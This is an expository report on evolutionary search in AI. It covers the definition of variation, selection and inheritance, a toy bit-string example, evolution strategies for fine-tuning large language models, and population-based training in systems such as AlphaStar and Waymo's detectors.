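# Evolutionary Search Methods in Modern AI Development

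## What counts as evolutionary search

Evolutionary search solves problems by making many candidate solutions, scoring them, and making new candidates from those that scored well. AI developers use it to adjust the weights of neural networks (the numbers that determine how a network behaves), tune the settings of a training run, choose a network's layout and, more recently, improve programs, with a language model writing each new version. Developers also have gradient descent, which uses calculus to change a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. They also have some theory to draw on, and language models that can often write a working program at the first attempt.

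Why is such a crude-looking procedure still used, and would it survive if designers were far more capable than today's? The answer depends heavily on what counts as evolutionary. A loose enough definition includes nearly all engineering, while a strict enough one includes hardly anything in current AI.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

Most definitions go back to *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. While these conditions hold, the population will change. They do not require genes, since any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do. They also do not require competition for scarce food. Two strains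 of bacteria growing in an excess of broth satisfy them if one divides faster.

One of Lewontin's examples is an experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants. The original type and one of the mutants both doubled every minute, but in the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the resistant mutant would outgrow the original by a factor of about 1,400 in 41 minutes, without anyone having to work out what a resistant molecule looks like.

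The three conditions apply almost unchanged on a computer. *Variation* means making new candidates that differ from existing ones, at random or with guidance. *Selection* means using scores to decide which candidates to keep or build on, and the program or test that produces the scores is the *evaluator*. *Inheritance* means new candidates come from earlier ones and keep much of their content. An evolutionary search repeats all three, and the set of candidates it holds at one time is its *population*.

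The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that inheritance requires no absolute degree of copying, and that it is enough for parent and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. He also insists that the differences between individuals must be part of the reason some reproduce more. If a program survives because of one lucky test run with a noisy evaluator, its content did not cause its high score, so its descendants inherit no advantage.

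In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar scheme for creative thought and other processes that produce knowledge, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". People generate trial ideas without knowing which will succeed, discard most and keep a few. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell did not cite Darwin and never claimed that the trials had to be random. He also never properly defined "blind", and his later attempt to replace it with "unjustified" did not catch on.

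Simonton, who for years had himself equated blind with random and now calls that a mistake, turns the matter into one of degree. Take a single trial idea. Let *p* be the probability that its maker comes up with it at once, *u* how useful it finally proves, and *v* how much the maker already knew about that usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea's "sightedness" is then

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*.

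When a plumber sees a familiar leak, immediately thinks of the right washer and knows it will work, the idea has a sightedness of 1. Simonton's example of a fairly creative idea, an informed hunch that paid off, has *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, which gives a sightedness of 0.045. These numbers are subjective and not reliable to the second decimal place. But *v* is useful because it distinguishes a designer who tests an idea to find out whether it works from one who is already confident and tests only to confirm it.

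Direct design is the case where *v* is close to 1. The designer works out a solution from an understanding of the problem, builds it, and tests it, expecting it to pass, so selection contributes little.

Gradient descent also differs from evolutionary search in how it finds improvements. Each new set of weights is the old set with small changes, as in inheritance, but gradient descent uses calculus to work out those changes from the error instead of trying several and discarding the worse ones. Biologists have long called these two processes instruction and selection. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a chapter of Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, opens with the observation that wherever something in biology looked like learning, scientists first proposed an instructive theory and later had to replace it with a selective one. That pattern does not extend to machine learning,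 because gradient descent is an instructive method that works.

### A hidden string of twenty bits

A toy problem shows how many evaluations these methods need. The target is a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones. A searcher submits strings, and the evaluator returns how many positions match the target.

Guessing afresh each time is hopeless. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, so independent guesses need about a million draws on average. (A guesser who keeps a list and never repeats a string needs half that.)

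Now suppose the searcher starts with a random string, which will typically have ten bits wrong, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeps the change unless it lowers the number of correct bits. When *k* bits are wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability *k*/20, so the next gain takes 20/*k* tries on average. That is two tries when ten bits are wrong and twenty tries when only one is. The total is

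20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 59.

Even from the worst possible start, with all twenty bits wrong, the average is only about 72.

This advantage depends entirely on the score. If the evaluator returns only "right" or "wrong" for the whole string, every wrong string scores the same, so the rule accepts every flip and the search becomes a random walk. Starting from ten wrong bits, it takes about 1.1 million tries on average, slightly more than guessing, because it keeps returning to strings it has just left. In Lewontin's terms, selection has no differences in fitness to act on until the search finds the right string.

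Visible partial success is not enough if offspring don't inherit it. In another variant, the evaluator first uses a fixed, randomly filled table to replace each submitted string with another, then counts the correct bits. Scores still range from 0 to 20, and a score of 15 looks like progress. But flipping one bit leads to an unrelated table entry, so the child of a string that scored 15 does no better on average than a fresh guess, even though it shares 19 of its parent's 20 bits.

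Lewontin's 1970 wording, which requires *fitness* to be heritable, fits evolutionary search because an engineer needs the population to improve as well as change. Godfrey-Smith points out that evolution as such needs less. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, average height will rise, even if height has no effect on reproduction in the next generation. Inheritance helps a search when partial success can be detected and offspring tend to keep it.

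Fifty-nine tries is far fewer than a million, but a person who understands the evaluator needs only twenty. She flips each bit of her starting string once, notes whether the count rises or falls, and works out the answer from the results. If she also had the scoring formula and let the bits take fractional values, one gradient would be enough, because the slope at each position is +1 where the hidden bit is 1 and −1 where it is 0. In this toy problem the formula contains the answer, so having it would be cheating. A developer training a neural network, however, can compute the error on a set of examples without knowing which weights would make it small, and that is the main reason gradient descent is the default there.

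### Borderline cases

Independent sampling, also known as best-of-N, means drawing many candidates from scratch and keeping the best. It has variation and selection but no inheritance. In the toy problem, the best of 59 random strings will typically have 15 of its 20 bits right, but the sixtieth draw uses nothing from the first 59. Lewontin treats a similar case at the origin of life: if the first large molecules each formed by condensation, with no existing molecule serving as a template, then there was no heredity and so "no possibility of natural selection". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* recounts that the biologist Richard Dawkins drew the same distinction between "one-off selection" of a stable configuration and "cumulative selection", in which each generation builds on the ones before.

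Godfrey-Smith uses the term "culling" for cases where disease kills one type in a population faster than another and nobody reproduces. He leaves culling out of his definition, but admits that the area is grey and that he chose where to draw the line. There is a practical reason to exclude independent sampling from evolutionary search too. It is the simplest alternative to evolutionary search, and measured comparisons between the two would make no sense if both had the same name.

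Hill climbing, the method that solved the toy problem in 59 tries, repeatedly changes the best candidate so far and keeps a change that scores at least as well. It has all three ingredients, so it counts as evolutionary search, of the smallest kind. Its population is the parent and the altered copy, and it discards one of them at each step. It gets stuck when every available single change makes things worse, even if two changes together would help. Holding a larger population is one remedy. A success for hill climbing is therefore evidence for inheritance and selection, but not evidence that a population of hundreds is needed.

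Many current systems keep an *archive*, a store of earlier candidates from which the search may draw parents. A program that looked mediocre at first can become a parent later, after a more promising line has stalled. A population with an archive is a clear case of evolutionary search, even though it has no neat generations. Most biological populations have none either. Godfrey-Smith notes that the textbook picture of one generation replacing another in step fits many insects and annual plants such as basil, but is an idealization for a population like the human one.

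Search that uses a language model to write new programs is hard to classify because the model can tailor its changes to the task. Given a parent program and its score, the model might identify an inner loop that repeats work and write a child program that stores the result. Such a change is not random, so the method does not count as evolutionary search if evolution requires blind variation.

Godfrey-Smith explicitly does not require variation to be undirected. Selection can act on directional variation, even variation directed toward what is useful, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. Philosophers have had the same dispute about science. In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) address the objection that scientists' conjectures are guided. A chemist puzzled by a compound, for example, looks at how similar compounds behave instead of making up explanations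 at random. Stein and Lipton accept that heuristics (rules of thumb) restrict the guesses, but argue that most of these heuristics came from earlier rounds of blind trial and retention, much as wings may have evolved from half-wings that first evolved for trapping insects. Principia Cybernetica Web explains Campbell's related idea, the "vicarious selector", as retained knowledge that screens new trials internally before the environment tests them.

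The screening idea applies well to language models, because a model proficient in a programming language will rarely submit a program that cannot run, which saves the evaluator a great deal of work. Stein and Lipton's reply applies less well. A language model's habits come largely from gradient descent on text that people wrote, so their account of where heuristics come from would need a separate argument. That account is also irrelevant to classification, which depends on how the running search works. A search is evolutionary if it selects parent programs by score and the children keep much of their parents' code, however skillfully the changes are made.

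Whether a method counts as evolutionary search is a separate question from whether evolution deserves credit for the result. If a developer reruns the search with parents chosen at random, or has the model write the same number of programs from scratch, and the final result is just as good, then the model's knowledge produced the result and the evolutionary machinery contributed nothing. As the model's *v* approaches 1, the process becomes direct design followed by a test.

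A designer revising her own drafts is close to this case and is also disputed. Gabora (2013), using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to argue against Campbell's theory, objects that making one sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches never compete as members of one generation. That seems right about Picasso, but it does not apply to a search in which the same evaluator scores every candidate by the same rule. The two differ in whether the criteria stay fixed, and when the designer changes what counts as success after each draft, the word "selection" no longer fits well. Reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, is disputed for other reasons.

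### Too wide and too narrow

Campbell eventually adopted a very wide definition. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue that a process can come to fit a requirement only through luck, prior guidance or selection. Prior guidance must itself come from either luck or earlier selection. Since luck cannot explain regular success, they conclude that selection explains nearly every case of fit. They apply this to the growth of crystals and to gravel, which collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres dislodge it everywhere else.

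This account may contain a deep point, but it is too broad to be useful here. An engineer who computes the right thickness for a beam relies on theories that, on this account, came from earlier selection, so her calculation also counts as a product of variation and selection. Direct design is then no longer an alternative, and "capable designers will keep using variation and selection" is true of every designer, including one who never runs a search. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, addresses the charge that so broad a thesis is an empty tautology. It answers that one could look for processes that produce knowledge without selection, and that the selectionist accounts of antibodies and brain development rest on empirical findings. That defends the thesis about antibodies, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an AI laboratory should run an evolutionary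 search or hire another engineer.

A narrow definition fails in a less obvious way. If evolution required random mutation, something like genes, or selection without human preference, then dog breeding and programs improved by language models would not count. Worse, a method would stop counting as soon as anyone made its variation smarter. An observer using this definition would report that capable designers abandon evolution, when they had only improved one of its three parts.

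This report's definition falls between these. It requires a search that a designer runs, with repeated variation, selection and inheritance, but does not limit how well informed the variation may be. Its boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since it does not specify how much code a child must keep. Godfrey-Smith is probably right that insisting on sharp boundaries leads to unproductive disputes about words.

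### The argument

With the terms fixed, the argument from the survival of these methods goes as follows.

1. Today's most capable designers use variation and selection to build AI.
2. They do so because on some problems it achieves what direct design cannot achieve as cheaply.
3. That reason would still hold for far more capable designers.

Therefore such designers would keep these methods.

In this argument, "variation and selection" must include inheritance. Otherwise, best-of-N sampling alone would make the opening premise true, and the argument would no longer be about evolution. The conclusion is only that capable designers keep evolutionary search among their tools, though they may use it rarely.

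Premise 1 needs evidence that leading developers ran evolutionary searches on systems they went on to train or deploy. That evidence would have to be detailed enough to show that all three ingredients were present, and give some idea of how much the searches contributed compared with everything else. A research paper in which an evolutionary method did well shows only that the method exists.

Premise 2 needs comparative evidence. People keep using methods out of habit, or because running a computer takes them less effort than thinking, so continued use doesn't show that a method is any good. The evidence has to come from trials that give evolutionary search and its alternatives the same budget, counting human labour and the running time of both the model and the evaluator. The alternatives have to include independent sampling, gradient descent where it applies, and a competent designer working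 directly. Including the designer matters because, in the twenty-bit string example, the method that beat guessing by a factor of nearly 18,000 still did worse than a person working by hand.

Premise 3 is about designers who do not exist yet, so the evidence can only be indirect. It would have to identify why evolutionary search outperforms other methods where it does. If the reason is that present designers do not understand the problem well enough, better designers may not need evolutionary search. If the reason is that no one can predict a candidate's score with less computation than running it takes, more capable designers might still benefit from evolutionary search, provided that variants of successful candidates still tend to succeed. We would also want to see how the benefit changes as the models writing the variants improve, and to have theoretical grounds for expecting that trend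 to continue.

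## Evolution strategies for training model weights

Evolution strategies (ES) compete with gradient descent more directly than most evolutionary methods do, because they also adjust the weights of a neural network. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most recent work builds on. Each round of this version has four steps.

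1. Take the current weights *w* and draw *n* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, each as long as the list of weights. The numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply each list by a small noise scale σ and add it to *w*. This makes *n* candidates.
3. Run every candidate on the task and record its score *F*.
4. Multiply each noise list by its candidate's score, average the results, and move the weights in that direction:

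*w* ← *w* + (α / *n*σ) × (*F*₁ε₁ + *F*₂ε₂ + … + *F*ₙεₙ)

The number α sets the step size. The program then discards all the candidates and starts again from the new weights. The method never differentiates the score, so the score can come from anything that returns a number.

Suppose a model has one weight, its score is −(*w* − 3)², and *w* is currently 0. Adding 0.1 gives a score of −8.41 and subtracting 0.1 gives −9.61. The score rises by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 6. The exact derivative, −2(*w* − 3), is also 6 at *w* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the score improves from −9 to −5.76.

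Trying each piece of noise in both directions, called antithetic or mirrored sampling, makes the slope estimate much more accurate. In the formula above, the candidate at 0.1 alone gives a slope of −84.1, which has the wrong sign, and the candidate at −0.1 alone gives +96.1. Both numbers are so large only because every nearby score is around −9, which is unrelated to the slope. Averaging the pair cancels this shared part and leaves 6. Subtracting the average score before multiplying has the same effect, and later versions do this.

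A noise list has one number for each model weight, so sending it between machines would use as much bandwidth as sending a gradient. Salimans and colleagues avoided this by sharing random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a random number generator's output. Each machine can regenerate the others' noise from their seeds, so it needs to receive only each candidate's score, which is a single number.

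### Why it looked hopeless for large models

In a model with a billion weights, almost all of any random direction is irrelevant to the task. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a score that changes linearly with the weights. The useful part of the update, which lies along the true gradient, has an average length of α. The useless part, which is perpendicular to the gradient, has a length of about α√((*d* − 1)/*n*), where *d* is the number of weights and *n* is the number of candidates. With 7 billion weights and 30 candidates, the useless part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Making them equal would take roughly as many candidates as there are weights, whereas gradient descent gets all 7 billion slopes from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

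Salimans and colleagues cited theory in which the number of steps ES needs grows in proportion to the number of weights. But they argued that the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. If we feed a linear model every input twice, it has twice as many weights but the same problem to solve, and ES does exactly as well once we halve the noise and the step size. Difficulty should instead depend on how many independent directions affect the score. This was plausible, but in 2017 nobody had tested it on anything close to a billion weights.

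### Robots and Atari games

Those early tests compared ES with reinforcement learning, which ordinarily adds randomness to each action the network takes. ES instead adds randomness to the weights once, then runs the altered network for a whole episode.

In experiments by Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, evolution strategies (ES) used data inefficiently but made up for it by scaling well across many machines. ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, it beat the published scores of A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 and lost on 28, using about the same amount of network computation but about three times as many game frames. On the hardest walking tasks, it needed up to eight times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

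A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested how much of this method was necessary. They replaced the neural network with a linear controller, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. They perturbed its weights in opposite pairs and divided each step by the spread of the scores. Their humanoid reached the highest reward yet reported, and it reached the usual threshold with at most one-fifteenth of the computation ES needed. They also repeated each task with 100 random seeds, when fewer than ten was normal. About 70% of runs succeeded on each task except one, where 20% did.

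Mania and colleagues' method uses the same loop of perturbing, scoring and averaging as ES, so their result is not evidence against random perturbation. They describe ES as a more complicated version of an algorithm that is at least 50 years old and that several fields have rediscovered. Their result casts more doubt on the benchmark, because if a linear controller can solve these walking tasks, success on them is little evidence that ES can train large networks.

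### Language models with billions of weights

For several years researchers mostly confined ES to networks of a few million weights or to small parts of larger ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then applied it to every weight of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of text, and ES only fine-tuned them for a particular task, using a population of 30.

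The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The comparison methods were PPO and GRPO, the two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, and every method got the same number of puzzle evaluations. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved and, for GRPO, reports the better of two settings.

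| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the other two methods separately for each model and used the same ES settings throughout. In a second test, they rewarded a model only for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the reward included a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. With ES, it never did this, even without a penalty. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and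 four runs per setting.

The wide margins come from one puzzle and mainly from one laboratory, Cognizant AI Lab. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues criticize the Countdown study for relying on a single dataset and for not thoroughly analysing how continued training affects a model's other abilities. *Hyper-ES* (2026) goes further and uses two lemmas to argue that direct ES becomes "ineffective and unstable" at this scale. "Ineffective" seems too strong, since other groups have also got direct ES to work.

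Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), one of those groups, report in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that ES is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks, a more modest claim than the table would suggest. Their main contribution is a kind of noise that requires far fewer random numbers. The weights in one layer form a grid, say 4,096 by 4,096, so each candidate normally needs nearly 17 million fresh random numbers for that layer alone, and the hardware spends much of its time moving those numbers around instead of calculating with them. Sarkar and colleagues draw two lists of 4,096 numbers, 8,192 in total, and fill the grid by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. The result is called *low-rank* noise. Each candidate's noise has a very simple pattern, but the average over many candidates does not, so the final update can still be complicated. Training billion-weight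 models with large populations became about a hundred times faster and reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. In one experiment the population was over a million.

### Why thirty candidates can be enough

The old worry about the update's direction was correct, since the model moves 15,000 units sideways for each unit uphill, but the model still improves. Dailey and colleagues, who are from the same laboratory as Qiu, argue that this is because most sideways movement does no harm. It lowers the score only where the score curves downward, and in their analysis the expected reduction is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the population size. Once that reduction is small compared with the gain from moving uphill, adding candidates helps very little. They checked this by taking snapshots of a 7-billion-weight model during training on small Sudoku puzzles and computing updates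 with different population sizes. The improvement per step grew with the population and then levelled off at around 30.

"No harm" here means no harm to the score ES maximizes. Dailey and colleagues cite separate work in which the total drift of the weights matched a random walk to within a few percent. It would not be very surprising if a long random walk that left Sudoku performance intact damaged unscored abilities, which would fit the complaint about forgetting.

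Even a population of 30 may be larger than necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) traces some failures of small populations to the way ES implementations rescale scores. With two candidates, the usual rescaling turns any difference in score into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer to one question moves the weights as far as a large real advantage would. Without this rescaling, ES with a population of two improved the performance of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Cho and Han do not claim that a population of two is always enough.

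Earlier training seems to matter too. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola report that weight changes that improve a given task are extremely rare in small models but common around large, well-trained ones. They are common enough there that Gan and Isola could draw random changes just once, keep the best few models and combine their answers by voting. This method, which uses selection but no inheritance, was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES, so the repeated generations in ES may add little for at least some fine-tuning tasks.

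The population of 30 works on language models that gradient descent has already trained. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations. Dailey and colleagues trained a digit recognizer from random weights with 16 candidates, but it had only 60,000 weights.

### Evolution, or a gradient estimate without calculus?

Evolutionary search normally makes progress because some offspring are better than their parent. The original 1965 evolution strategy compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Salimans and colleagues still thought it crucial that the noise occasionally produce individuals with a better return.

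Today's ES can improve a model even when every candidate scores worse than the parent. For example, if training has brought the one-weight model to *w* = 2.96, its score is −0.0016, and the candidates at 3.06 and 2.86 score −0.0036 and −0.0196. Hill climbing would reject both and stay where it is. ES divides the difference between their scores by the 0.2 distance between them, which gives the correct slope of 0.08, so a small increase in *w* improves the model.

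Dailey and colleagues found the same thing in real training runs. Partway through the Sudoku training, the share of candidates that beat their parent fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. With much smaller noise, some candidates did beat the parent, yet training made far less progress because random fluctuations in the score swamped the differences between candidates. They also tried a method closer to ordinary selection, replacing the average with a small step toward the best of the 30 candidates. This worked, but clearly less well than using all 30. Bad candidates are also useful in the average, because the weights move in the opposite direction from their noise.

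All this favours the view that ES is a way of estimating a gradient. The best-known argument against it is in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Finite differences, the standard way to estimate a slope without calculus, involve making a tiny change and measuring how the score responds. Lehman and colleagues point out that because ES often makes larger changes, it maximizes the average score of a cloud of models around *w* rather than the score of *w* itself.

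The two goals have the same slope everywhere in the one-weight example, but Lehman and colleagues built two-dimensional landscapes where their slopes differ. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, ES with large noise stops partway, because further along too many of its candidates would fall off the sides, while finite differences continue to the top. When a flat strip of zero score separates the search from higher ground, finite differences get stuck, but ES crosses the strip because some of its candidates land on the far side. Lehman and colleagues also trained humanoid controllers to about the same score with ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm (which keeps the top few percent of each generation and mutates them), then added noise to the finished weights. The ES controllers kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

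I think this shows that large-noise ES is more than a crude version of ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't make ES evolutionary. Lehman and colleagues themselves describe it as following the gradient of the cloud's average score. The genetic algorithm, the clearest case of evolution in the experiment, produced the least robust controllers of the three methods. Robustness seems to come from averaging over large noise, which isn't distinctively evolutionary. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES update and a finite-difference estimate become the same as the population grows. But its finite differences use perturbations as large as those of ES, while Lehman and colleagues had tiny ones in mind, so the proof doesn't really contradict them.

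In the terms defined earlier, ES has variation and inheritance, since each new model is the old one with small changes, but whether it has selection is doubtful. A candidate's score determines how much it contributes to the next model, but no candidate survives or becomes a parent. Some versions come closer to selection. Mania and colleagues improved their method on certain tasks by discarding the least promising directions before averaging, which cut the episodes needed to train a simulated four-legged walker from about 60,500 to 20,800. Even so, the success of ES is mostly evidence that learning from the scores of random trials is effective, and only weak evidence that candidates need to compete.

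### Where it is worth using

Developers usually choose ES because the score can't be differentiated, but this alone isn't a strong reason, since reinforcement learning handles such scores too. ES has a clearer advantage when it is hard to tell which action earned the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient estimate gets noisier as episodes get longer, unless the developer adds corrections that can bias it. The noise in the ES estimate doesn't depend on episode length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES for a related reason. Its score depends on how the model's direct answer fits with a separate answer about its own knowledge, while standard gradient training works on individual examples.

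The reduction in hardware requirements is more certain. ES has no backward pass, so it doesn't need to store the intermediate results that gradient descent does. Salimans and colleagues estimated that omitting the backward pass cuts computation per episode by about two thirds. Qiu and colleagues added and removed the noise one layer at a time, so they needed extra memory for only a single layer. ES can also train networks that use only integer arithmetic, where ordinary gradients are awkward to compute.

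None of this helps much when a good gradient is easy to compute, as it is when training a language model to predict text. Sarkar and colleagues did get a whole-number language model to predict text slightly better than a conventional Transformer trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But the two networks had different designs, and the Transformer used plain gradient descent, without the refinements developers normally add. Adding noise to the weights of a trained model is also not always a good way to get varied outputs. In a 2026 test, it did worse than ordinary sampling at finding programs.

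## Population-based training of neural networks

Population-based training (PBT) uses gradient descent to adjust a network's weights and selection to adjust the settings of the training run. Evolution strategies, by contrast, replace gradient descent as the method for adjusting the weights.

Engineers call these settings *hyperparameters*. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, the model's performance fluctuates or collapses, and if it is too low, training wastes computing time. Gradient descent doesn't set the learning rate, so the developer has to choose it, and the best value often changes during training.

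Developers have long searched for good hyperparameters in two ways. In a parallel search, they train many models at once, each with independently sampled hyperparameters, and keep the best. In a sequential search, they use the results of each finished run to choose the hyperparameters for the next. Sequential search tends to find better hyperparameters, but it requires many full training runs, one after another.

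### Copying the stronger models

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues combined the two approaches in a single round of parallel training. A common version of their algorithm has five steps.

1. Start a population of models with random weights and randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Train each model by gradient descent for a while.
3. Score each model on whatever the developer cares about.
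4. Overwrite each model in the bottom 20% with the weights and hyperparameters of a random model from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

This example uses invented numbers to show one round with four models and one hyperparameter, the learning rate. With so few models, the algorithm replaces only the worst one with a copy of the best.

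| Model | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Selection step | Learning rate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100 | 31 | Overwrite with C | 0.0020 × 1.2 = 0.0024 |
| B | 0.0050 | 52 | Keep | 0.0050 |
| C | 0.0020 | 58 | Keep | 0.0020 |
| D | 0.0005 | 44 | Keep | 0.0005 |

Models A and C now have identical weights and continue training at slightly different learning rates. A random search would have kept training the original A at 0.0100 until the end.

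Suppose that after the second round A has the highest score and D the lowest. The algorithm overwrites D with A and multiplies the learning rate by 0.8. The weights now in D have trained at 0.0020 and then at 0.0024, and will next train at 0.00192. This sequence is a *schedule*, and nobody had to write it in advance. Searching over whole schedules would be impractical, because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of training.

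Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) on English-to-German translation, and it found a schedule that started with a very low learning rate, raised it a thousandfold and then lowered it roughly exponentially. Engineers had already reached a very similar schedule through extensive hand tuning. PBT improved the translation score from 22.30 to 22.65, a small gain over a strong baseline. The gains were larger on some games, where PBT was compared with a random search using the same number of models. Average performance rose from 93% to 106% of human level on a set of 3D tasks and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, but only from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks.

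### What selection contributes

PBT is a clearer case of evolutionary search than ES because it makes random changes, overwrites weaker models and gives each copy its parent's full set of weights. But the random changes affect only a few hyperparameters, so PBT avoids the difficulty of searching billions of directions at random. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the process mathematically as continuous training interrupted by occasional jumps, in which models restart from copies of the fittest.

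Copying the weights matters as much as finding good hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues show this by training two models on a toy problem with two weights, both starting at 0.9 and both ideally 0. One model's hyperparameters let gradient descent improve only the first weight, and the other's only the second. Trained separately, each model ends with one weight still at 0.9. If the weaker model regularly copies the stronger one's weights, it can then improve the remaining weight. In the 3D tasks, copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters worked less well than copying both.

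Some of the gain also comes from luck during training. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) gave 32 controllers for a simulated robot the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights between them. On two kinds of robot, this beat training 32 controllers independently. A lucky discovery during training is stored in the weights, so the copies inherit it, which is not true of a lucky test score.

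### Capture the Flag, Waymo and the StarCraft league

The method's best-known successes date from 2018 and 2019. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III. Each five-minute match produced only one win-or-loss signal, so each agent also received its own rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agents on those rewards, while PBT adjusted the rewards according to which agents won. On new maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Two professional game testers won only 25% of their games against a fixed pair of agents, even after twelve hours of practice.

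The agents had faster reactions at short range and better aim than the humans, but they still won more often when the researchers reduced their accuracy to human level. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned rewards levelled off below strong human players. But the full system also had a new network design, so its performance can't be attributed to PBT alone.

Waymo, the self-driving car company, used PBT to train a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, reports that the network produced 24% fewer false positives than a hand-tuned equivalent while still finding over 99% of the pedestrians. It also outperformed Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources. These are the company's own figures. Waymo then used PBT on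 many other models.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, used a population because a strategy's score in a competitive game depends on the opponents it faces. When developers use a population to tune a learning rate, by contrast, they score each model on a fixed test, and a developer who already knew the best schedule could train one model without a population.

Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that plays B and trains only against its latest self will learn A, then C, then B again. Each version beats the previous one, but the agent makes no overall progress. If it has to play against all three strategies, it can't succeed just by switching to whichever one beats the last.

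In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built a league of twelve agents. Three main agents trained against current and past players, playing more often against those that beat them. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Every agent periodically saved a copy of itself as a future opponent, which produced almost 900 players over 44 days. Imitation of human games had already brought the agents above 84% of human players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8%.

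In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. An exploiter can be valuable even if it loses to most of the league, but PBT would overwrite a model that scored so badly. The league trained its players with reinforcement learning, kept the old ones, and occasionally reset the exploiters to the network trained on human games. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that some problems need a population, but weaker evidence that selecting among the population's members helps.

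### Early winners and late bloomers

PBT evaluates models before they have finished training. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model's score immediately, because the model settles into the best solution nearby. Models with higher rates score lower at that point, so PBT overwrites them, even if they would later have found a better solution. After several rounds, every model may have a low learning rate and nearly the same weights. One simulated humanoid learned to run on one leg, and abandoning that gait would have reduced its reward too much in the short term.

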